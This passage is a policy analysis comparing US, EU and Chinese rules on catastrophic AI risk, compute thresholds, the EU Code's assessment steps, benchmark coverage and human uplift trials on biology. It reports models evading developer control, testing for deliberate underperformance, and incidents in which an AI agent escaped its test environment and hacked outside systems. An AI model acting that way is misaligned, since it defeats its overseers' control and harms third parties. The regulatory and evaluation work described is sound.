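The harm must be large enough and must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list. *Labor Code section 1107*, which has a nearly identical definition, first lists expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. It then lists conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, if a person did it. SB 53 also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

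These conditions exclude some very serious events. If a model helped with ten unconnected attacks that each killed 10 people, none would reach the threshold, despite the 100 deaths. The cyberattack item covers a model that attacks a hospital network by itself, but apparently not one that a criminal directs at every stage. The weapons item does cover help to a human attacker. The EU's item on cyber offence covers both kinds of cyberattack, since it includes lowering the barriers for malicious people.

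The threshold fell from more than 100 victims to 50 during drafting, according to two analyses by the California State Assembly. Neither number marks a natural boundary between a disaster and a catastrophe. A biological attack that started an epidemic would probably exceed both, so the reduction matters more for contained attacks, such as the release of a toxic chemical in one building.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act. The Kiowa County Press reported that the bill was aimed at "critical harm", such as an event that killed or badly injured over 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from large-scale weapons or from AI committing criminal acts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls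 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, align it with California's law, including that law's concept of catastrophic risk and its threshold of 50 people. They take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk.

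Neither law covers a model that persuades large numbers of people to change their votes, even by deceiving them. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts California's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy. The closest item to manipulation is theft by deception, which SB 53 lists among the crimes a model might commit without supervision. A model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion in one incident might be covered.

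California regulates some related harms in products. A separate 2025 law requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. But that law applies to the company that runs the chatbot, and doesn't require a model's developer to test how well the model can manipulate people.

### US federal policy

The federal government listed similar risks before the states did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose to security, public health or safety. It gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Manipulation was not among them, though other parts of the order addressed discrimination and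 the labelling of AI-generated content. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Federal policy has since relied on the executive branch's dealings with companies. A June 2026 order concerns early government access to models, and a White House accord with companies followed in September. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. The sponsors' concerns include loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon by hostile governments or terrorists. The bill also mentions critical infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs, so it is broader than the state laws.

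### China

China's main list of risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, non-binding guidance that technical bodies published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that AI could undermine existing controls on knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also covers the risks of cyberattacks, AI escaping human control, the use of AI to spread false information and shape opinion, and emotional dependence on human-like systems.

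The regulator went further on dependence in December 2025, in draft rules on human-like chatbots. The draft would forbid providers from manipulating users emotionally or designing a service to make them addicted. It would also require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Like California's chatbot law, these rules would apply to products that people talk to, whether or not the underlying model is at the frontier.

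European and Chinese officials have somewhat different concerns about influence on the public. The EU's Code refers to damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so officials there may treat political criticism, but not official propaganda, as a danger to the public.

### The lists compared

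The table shows which large-scale risks from advanced AI each text lists. A "no" means the text does not list the risk, even if the same government regulates it elsewhere.

| Text | Biological threats | Manipulation | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Yes | Partly: disinformation | Yes | Yes: self-replication | None |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | Yes | Partly: disinformation | Yes | Yes | None |
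| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| California, SB 53 | Yes: expert-level help | No | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | No | As in California | Yes | As in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
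| China, Framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes: influence on opinion, emotional dependence | Yes | Yes | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 (evidence review) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Every row includes biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Manipulation is the only column with any "no" entries, and all three are for American texts. The eight mentions of biological threats are not eight independent judgements that the danger is real, because Recital 110 borrows from the G7 code, New York copied California, and Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and was also one of the chairs of the Code's drafting.

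The United States belongs to the G7, which named disinformation as a risk in its voluntary 2023 code. American officials had therefore accepted that disinformation was a risk, but they have been less willing to attach legal duties to it.

### Why American laws leave manipulation out

The most obvious obstacle is free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political persuasion, including much that is misleading, and courts have applied it to laws that only require disclosure. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the law probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. SB 53 is also largely a disclosure law. If it required developers to publish their approach to political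 manipulation, they could sue on similar grounds. Few would claim a constitutional right to withhold information about their safeguards against biological weapons.

That doesn't prove that legislators left manipulation out for this reason, or that every rule on the subject would fail. A duty to measure how persuasive a model is and report the result confidentially seems easier to defend than a duty to publish a policy on misinformation. The EU has more room to regulate, because European law allows proportionate limits on expression. Even so, the second version of the Code notes that its discrimination category doesn't cover the lawful exercise of free expression, which suggests that the drafters expected the objection.

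A threshold of deaths and property damage is also a poor measure of manipulation. If a model talked to 10 million voters and changed the votes of 1% of them, it would shift 100,000 votes, enough to decide many elections, without killing anyone or damaging property. Investigators could show this had happened only if they knew how those people would have voted otherwise. Similarly, a model that discriminated by wrongly rejecting 1% of 2 million job applicants would harm 20,000 people without coming near the Californian threshold.

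A numerical threshold gives companies and courts the definite standard Hochul wanted from the RAISE Act, but only for the severity of a harm. A developer must still judge whether the risk of a biological attack is "foreseeable and material", and nobody has a record of past AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate that. So legislators who prefer biological risk because it's countable are considering only how easy the harm would be to count after an attack. The probability of an attack may be as hard to estimate as the effect of a manipulation campaign.

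The remaining reason is that testing methods may be less developed for manipulation. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer to a technical question is correct, but there is no equivalent check for how persuasive an answer is, because that depends on the listener, the subject and the length of the conversation. The EU's drafters considered whether workable assessments existed and still kept manipulation, so they evidently thought the methods were good enough or soon would be.

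In practice, the two legal systems differ less for some companies than the table suggests. An American developer that signs the EU's Code must assess manipulation before it sells a model in the EU, and it will usually sell the same model at home. A developer that doesn't offer its model in the EU has no such duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

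## How a model's capability triggers legal duties

The AI Act requires a provider to assess the risks of biological attacks and manipulation only if its model is legally classified as having systemic risk. Ideally, this classification would depend on what the model can do, but legislators started from the compute used to train it and let the Commission add models that this measure misses.

### Two routes to systemic-risk status

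Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this class. It also lists 10²³ FLOP as the threshold above which a model counts as general-purpose. The provider of a model between the two thresholds normally has no systemic-risk duties.

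A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to send the notice well before training ended. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to convince the Commission.

The other route is a Commission decision under Article 51(1)(b), which can bring in a model below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

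- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, with biological sequences as one example
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

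The mention of biological sequences would let the Commission classify a fairly small model because of what it can do in biology. But the model must be general-purpose, which most biological design tools are not. The criteria on reach suit manipulation better, since a chatbot with 50 million users may influence more people than a more capable one with 50,000.

The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation, for example if better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. When the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold might change and that it covered every frontier model at the time. The figure appears unchanged since then.

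California and New York set a compute threshold ten times higher. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure. The developer in the example would need more than eight times its planned compute to fall under either law. Both states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups even though lower revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer.

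### Is compute a good proxy?

The best argument for using compute is that a provider can estimate it before training ends. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also exempts nearly every provider, because a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros when legislators chose the figure.

Compute is also harder to fake than a test result. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, but hiding a large training run would mean hiding chips, electricity use and cloud invoices. This advantage matters only if somebody checks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

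The main objection to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train this year would take 6 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.5 × 10²⁴ two years after that. It would be just as dangerous, but the presumption would no longer apply. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies cross the threshold with models that are well behind the frontier. The Commission could raise the threshold to exclude these weaker models or lower it to catch the efficient ones, but not both.

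The training total excludes the compute that users need to run a model, which leaves another gap. If a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, a user who lets it try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided the attempts are independent. This helps only if the user can recognise the right answer. The rules can also miss further training by other companies. A company becomes a provider only if its further training uses a third of the original compute, but far less may be enough to improve one dangerous skill.

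Regulators also can't tell from the total which danger a model poses. Two developers could use the same amount of compute, but one could remove virology papers from the training data while the other kept them. Their models would differ in biological risk but have the same legal status. President Biden's revoked order tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

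These objections show that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they are weaker against its use in the AI Act, which is to decide who has to run tests. If a model is wrongly classified as a systemic risk, a large company has to do some unneeded testing, and it can contest the classification. The main weakness is that a capable model can fall below the threshold. The duties then apply only if the Commission notices the model, which may happen after release.

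### The Code's assessment, step by step

Once a model is in the class, its provider needs a way to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* first write a framework setting out their methods and risk tiers. They run light tests during development and a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market.

The assessment begins with a list of risks, which always includes CBRN attacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A biological scenario might involve a person without laboratory training who uses the model as a tutor. A manipulation scenario might involve a political consultancy that runs hundreds of thousands of private conversations before a vote. The scenarios determine what to test. For the first, the provider needs to measure how much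 a beginner gains from the model, and for the second, how far long conversations shift opinions.

The provider then gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as published research, records of past incidents and forecasts. The rest comes from testing the model with question sets, experts who try to misuse it, or uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Testers must bring out the model's full ability, using at least the skill and resources they expect a real attacker to have, and check whether it is deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

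The provider uses this evidence to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. It may express the estimate in numbers or words, so one company can report a 2% chance where another writes "unlikely". Words may be more honest for biological threats because there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to calculate from, but they make companies' estimates hard to compare.

Next, the provider compares the model with its risk tiers. Providers must define tiers by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For the four specified risks, they can't substitute another kind of criterion. They must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a biology tier starts at a score of 60% on some test and the model scores 54%. If testers think a determined user could gain another 10 points with better prompts and tools, the provider should treat the model as having reached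 the tier.

The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not set a maximum probability of an epidemic or a maximum number of votes that a model may shift, so a provider could set a lenient limit, meet it, and have followed most of the procedure. But it must justify the limit to the AI Office, which can object.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include refusal training, filters, and initially giving access only to vetted customers. They must withstand attempts to get around them.

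Finally, the provider must send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the provider to show only flattering results. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release. It may let a provider acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if a shorter one arrives on time, so customers could be using a model for up to three weeks before the AI Office has all the evidence.

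Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents separately. They have 10 days to report a death after learning that their model was involved, and 15 days to report a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The incident rules will probably work better for biological harm than for manipulation, because a death is much easier to notice than a manipulated voter.

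### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" exemption

Because a company has an interest in the result when it evaluates its own model, signatories must also have qualified outsiders test their models. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or be under its control, though the company chooses them. If it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

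After a model's release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

These duties don't apply to a risk for which the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant light tests, and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, a model that is better at biology but no more persuasive could need outside testing only for biological risk.

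This makes sense for a provider that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already tested, but it has two weaknesses. First, a reference model may have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, and so may never have gone through the Code's assessment. Second, providers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Each new model can become the reference for the next once it has passed its own full assessment, so ten releases that each score one point higher could add up to a ten-point gain with no outside test. The AI Office would have to compare reports over several years to notice the total gain.

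### How well existing tests cover the four risks

All of this depends on having good tests, and the public ones are a weak basis. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and propensities in the Code that each one tested. The researchers then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the full set, after checking that its labels mostly agreed with the experts'. They grouped the labels under the Code's four specified risks:

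| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes 104,640 questions on hallucination and 56,249 on discriminatory bias. Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions for which a wrong answer, such as an incorrect date for a battle, counts as a made-up fact. Such errors aren't manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Even fewer directly cover CBRN capabilities: 17 questions, or less than 0.01%.

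The Code doesn't explicitly link capabilities and propensities to risks, so Prandi and colleagues chose which ones belong to each risk, and other experts might choose differently. Their 194,955 questions also leave out tests that companies use, such as biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on those tests. The study therefore shows that an outsider can learn very little about biological risk from a model's scores on the best-known public benchmarks, but not that companies fail to test for it.

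A newer project by Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tries to fill the gap with tests closer to the Code's categories. They ran 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks on 18 models. They reworded or reframed each question in four ways and also placed it in a realistic work setting with documents and a conversation history. They didn't count answers to the original questions, because those questions may have been in the models' training data. Answers are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

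The dashboard can show an average or a worst case. If a model scores 90 on all four variations of a question and 30 in the work setting, its average is 60, because the variations together count as much as the setting. Its worst case is 30. Across the 18 models, the worst-case scores are between about 15 and 37 points below the averages. An attacker can rephrase a request until something works, so the worst case is the more useful figure for misuse. These are the worst-case scores by provider:

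| Provider | CBRN | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 48.1 |
| Google | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 39.1 |
| Meta | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 26.7 |

Users can also lower the scores of more capable models. With *s* for the safety score, *c* for a general measure of capability and *w* for a weight between 0 and 1, the formula is:

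score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

At a weight of 0, the score depends only on behaviour. At 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or about 57, while a model with the same safety score and a capability of 30 gets about 75. The penalty reflects the idea that a failure by a stronger model could do more harm. But it is based on general capability, so a model that is excellent at law and very poor at biology loses points on CBRN as well.

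The CBRN score is the average of two tests of whether a model helps with dangerous requests. It therefore measures safeguards and propensity much more than capability. Emmerson and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge but left it out of the score. On that test, where a low score means that the model knows more, Anthropic and Mistral both got 8.1. Yet their CBRN scores are 85.7 and 9.4. Their models seem to have similar knowledge, and the large gap comes from how readily they share it. (The worst-case method exaggerates the knowledge somewhat, since one right answer in five tries counts against the model. With four options per question, pure guessing would score about 24.)

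Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Google's models scored 97.2 on one of the two CBRN tests and 24.6 on the other, so their average of 60.9 is far from both scores.

The manipulation score is harder to interpret. It averages eleven tests, six of which concern attitudes to autocrats, authoritarian values or human rights. Another measures whether a model agrees to persuade someone for an unethical purpose, and another measures whether it flatters users or tries to keep them talking. None measures whether the model changes anyone's mind, which requires experiments on people. A persuasive model with liberal democratic opinions could do well on many of these tests.

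The rewording is less reliable for manipulation too. A human checker compared rewritten items with the originals and judged that 79% of the CBRN items still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. The checker saw 24 items for each risk, so these percentages are rough. Emmerson and colleagues don't present the dashboard as a measure of legal compliance, and a provider couldn't use it to show that it had assessed manipulation properly. The dashboard is more useful for biology, as a warning that some companies' models comply with harmful requests far more easily than others.

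### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and restrict access to a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, which could ruin the smaller company. Refusing an information request is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

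The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel could matter a lot because the AI Office sees only a company's finished report, while an employee may know that the risk estimate left out an awkward result.

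Attention soon shifted to two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

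Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that a model can cause harm during testing, before it is on the market. Companies that sign the Code accept that their duties cover development before release, so it should be harder for them to argue that the Act doesn't cover such harm.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The incidents concern hacking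 and loss of control. No publicly known case has yet tested whether a provider properly assessed biological risk or manipulation.

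## Language models and biological attacks: the argument and the evidence

The case for regulating AI models to prevent biological attacks rests on an argument about what holds attackers back today and on a fairly small body of evidence, most of it about language models rather than biological design tools.

### Two dangers in one definition

According to Appendix 1.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a model could add to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved". Either can happen at any stage, from designing a weapon to acquiring or using it.

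The first is about how many people could attempt an attack, and the second about how much harm an attack would do. A simple product keeps them apart:

expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm per successful attack

Suppose 20 people attempt a biological attack over ten years, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000. The expected toll is 200 deaths. A model that doubles the number of people who try and triples their chances raises the toll to 1,200. A model that is useless to beginners but makes a successful attack ten times as deadly raises it from 200 to 2,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a model can add to the toll by making successful attacks more likely or by making them deadlier. Evidence about one danger can't settle the other. An experiment with students gives some evidence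 about barriers to entry, but very little about what a trained team could do.

The word "accidents" widens the definition further, to include the risk that a well-meaning researcher would make something dangerous with a model's help and it would escape from the laboratory.

### The argument for duties on models

No law sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some people who would like to carry out a biological attack don't, because they lack the knowledge or skill.
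2. Language models supply part of what they lack.
3. This help is significantly greater than what they could get from a search engine and other ordinary tools.
4. Duties on the companies that make the models reduce the danger.

If the third premise is false, for example, a model provides only what a library already offers, and restricting it hampers biologists without stopping any attackers. For the Code's second danger, the first premise should instead be that a lack of rare expertise keeps groups that already have some skill from doing more harm.

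### Few attackers and scarce materials

Very few people want to kill strangers with a disease that might spread to their own families. Most of those who want to kill at random choose guns or bombs, and a government that wants biological weapons can hire biologists. So there may be almost no one who has the motive and lacks only the knowledge. The Code includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk that a provider should consider.

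Even very few people can matter, though, since the expected toll in the example came from only 20 people in ten years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried biological attacks. It had money and trained scientists, yet those attacks killed nobody. One case can't prove the premise, but it shows that a group can have the motive and fail because it lacks the skill.

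Relying on experts can also be a problem for governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Leaders who hide a programme's purpose from its staff presumably fear that some would refuse to take part or would reveal it. If a model could do part of the researchers' work, the leaders would need to recruit and deceive fewer people.

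The objection about materials is stronger. A language model can't supply a laboratory or its contents, and an attack fails if any stage fails. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 3.1%. A model that raises every stage to 60% raises the overall chance to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high. But if one of the five stages is obtaining something scarce, with a 1% chance of success, and the others remain at 50%, the overall chance is about 0.06%. Even perfect help with the other four stages raises it only to 1%.

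One strong barrier therefore limits what a model can add while the barrier lasts. This is a good reason to protect such barriers, but a weaker reason to ignore models. A rise from 0.06% to 1% is still more than sixteenfold, and the 1% figure for the scarce stage may also rise, since the Code's definition includes help with acquisition.

### Knowledge tests and hands-on skill

The second premise has the most evidence behind it, and there is no longer serious doubt that models know a great deal of biology. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude models overtook the expert baseline on a virology test within about a year. By August 2026 Anthropic was describing its Fable 5 model as better than experts at some highly complex tasks in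 biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on several biological tasks done on a computer.

These tests don't show whether a beginner can use that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the test questions in technical language. The results therefore apply to someone who already knows what to ask. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong or incomplete.

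Sceptics add that much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and can't easily write down. On this view, a model mostly supplies text, which was never scarce, and doesn't give an attacker the skills that take practice. Researchers can test this by giving people a model and observing what they manage to do.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers measure it by comparing the success rate of people who have the model with that of a group who don't. They report either the ratio of the two rates or the difference between them.

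Imagine a model that scores 90% on a biology test on which experts average 40%. Researchers then ask four groups of 100 beginners to complete the same laboratory task:

| What the group may use | Successes out of 100 | How the new model's group compares |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 2 | 6 times as many |
| A search engine | 10 | 1.2 times as many |
| A search engine and an older, free model | 11 | 1.09 times as many |
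| A search engine and the new model | 12 | – |

The test score is 90% in every row, and it doesn't predict any of the ratios. The developer could truthfully announce a sixfold gain or almost none, depending on the comparison group. The group with a search engine is the natural comparison for the regulators' third premise, since an attacker would have one anyway.

Comparing a new model with an older one measures only how much the new release adds to the danger, so it can make a dangerous model look harmless. If 10 people succeeded with a search engine, 50 with the older model and 51 with the new one, the new release would add almost nothing, but both models would be a serious problem.

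Ratios can mislead too. A rise in the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 is fourfold, but 9,996 of every 10,000 people still fail. A rise from 30% to 60% is only a doubling but would be much more alarming.

### Trials with people

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the published uplift trials. In 2024, an exercise with 15 small teams compared a model plus the web with the web alone, and a trial with 30 experts tested Anthropic's Claude 3. Neither found significant uplift. A later controlled trial of two of Anthropic's 2025 models found uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the more capable Opus 4. The ratios rose with capability, but the trials differed in participants and design, so the results don't establish a trend.

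Two larger trials followed in February 2026. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both, describes them as the most rigorous attempts so far to measure this risk. The trials tested models of the same generation but had very different results, apparently because participants in one worked at a computer and those in the other worked in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, of a kind that can serve good or harmful ends. Some worked with language models and others with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with a model, and beginners who had a model often came close to expert scores or passed them.

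Beginners with models in this trial were accurate a little over 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those without, a large gain of about three and a half times. The trial's headline figure is 4.16 times, but the margin of error printed beside it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure and comes out higher than a plain ratio of percentages. Models did not improve scores on every test. On long-form virology questions, the group without models scored 0.58 and the group with them 0.53, which was not a statistically significant difference.

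### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received four hours of training in using such models.

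The participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to choose. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The models therefore made no detectable difference to whether beginners completed these tasks.

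This does not show that the models made no difference. So few participants succeeded that the results are consistent with the model group having anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

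The more detailed measures mostly favoured the group with models. On the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of that group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

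The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that isn't statistically significant, which seems about right.

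Records of how participants used the models help explain the modest effect. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details, and participants with models requested supplies sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. By the last week, participants with models found them less useful than they had in week two, while participants without them had become more convinced that models would have helped.

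The trial supports the objection about hands-on skill, but it also suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up than specialists assumed, even without AI. They had expected the easiest core task to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half the internet group completed it alone. The barrier to entry therefore looks lower, which also leaves less of it for a model to remove.

The trial was easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Its success rates therefore overstate how often real attackers would succeed, with or without a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over it.

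### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The models in the laboratory trial date from August 2025 or earlier, and some of the obstacles the researchers recorded have probably shrunk since then. Wrong technical details hindered one of the harder tasks, and the newest models have improved most clearly in their accuracy on problems of that kind. People have also had another year of practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention specialised biology tools that already make fewer of these technical errors.

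Other obstacles have little to do with the information a model can provide. A beginner still has to learn what a procedure looks and feels like, which may be why video did so well, so multiplying the 2025 result by a general measure of AI progress would be a mistake. The result suggests that in mid-2025 most beginners failed with or without a model. The share who would fail today is unknown but probably somewhat smaller.

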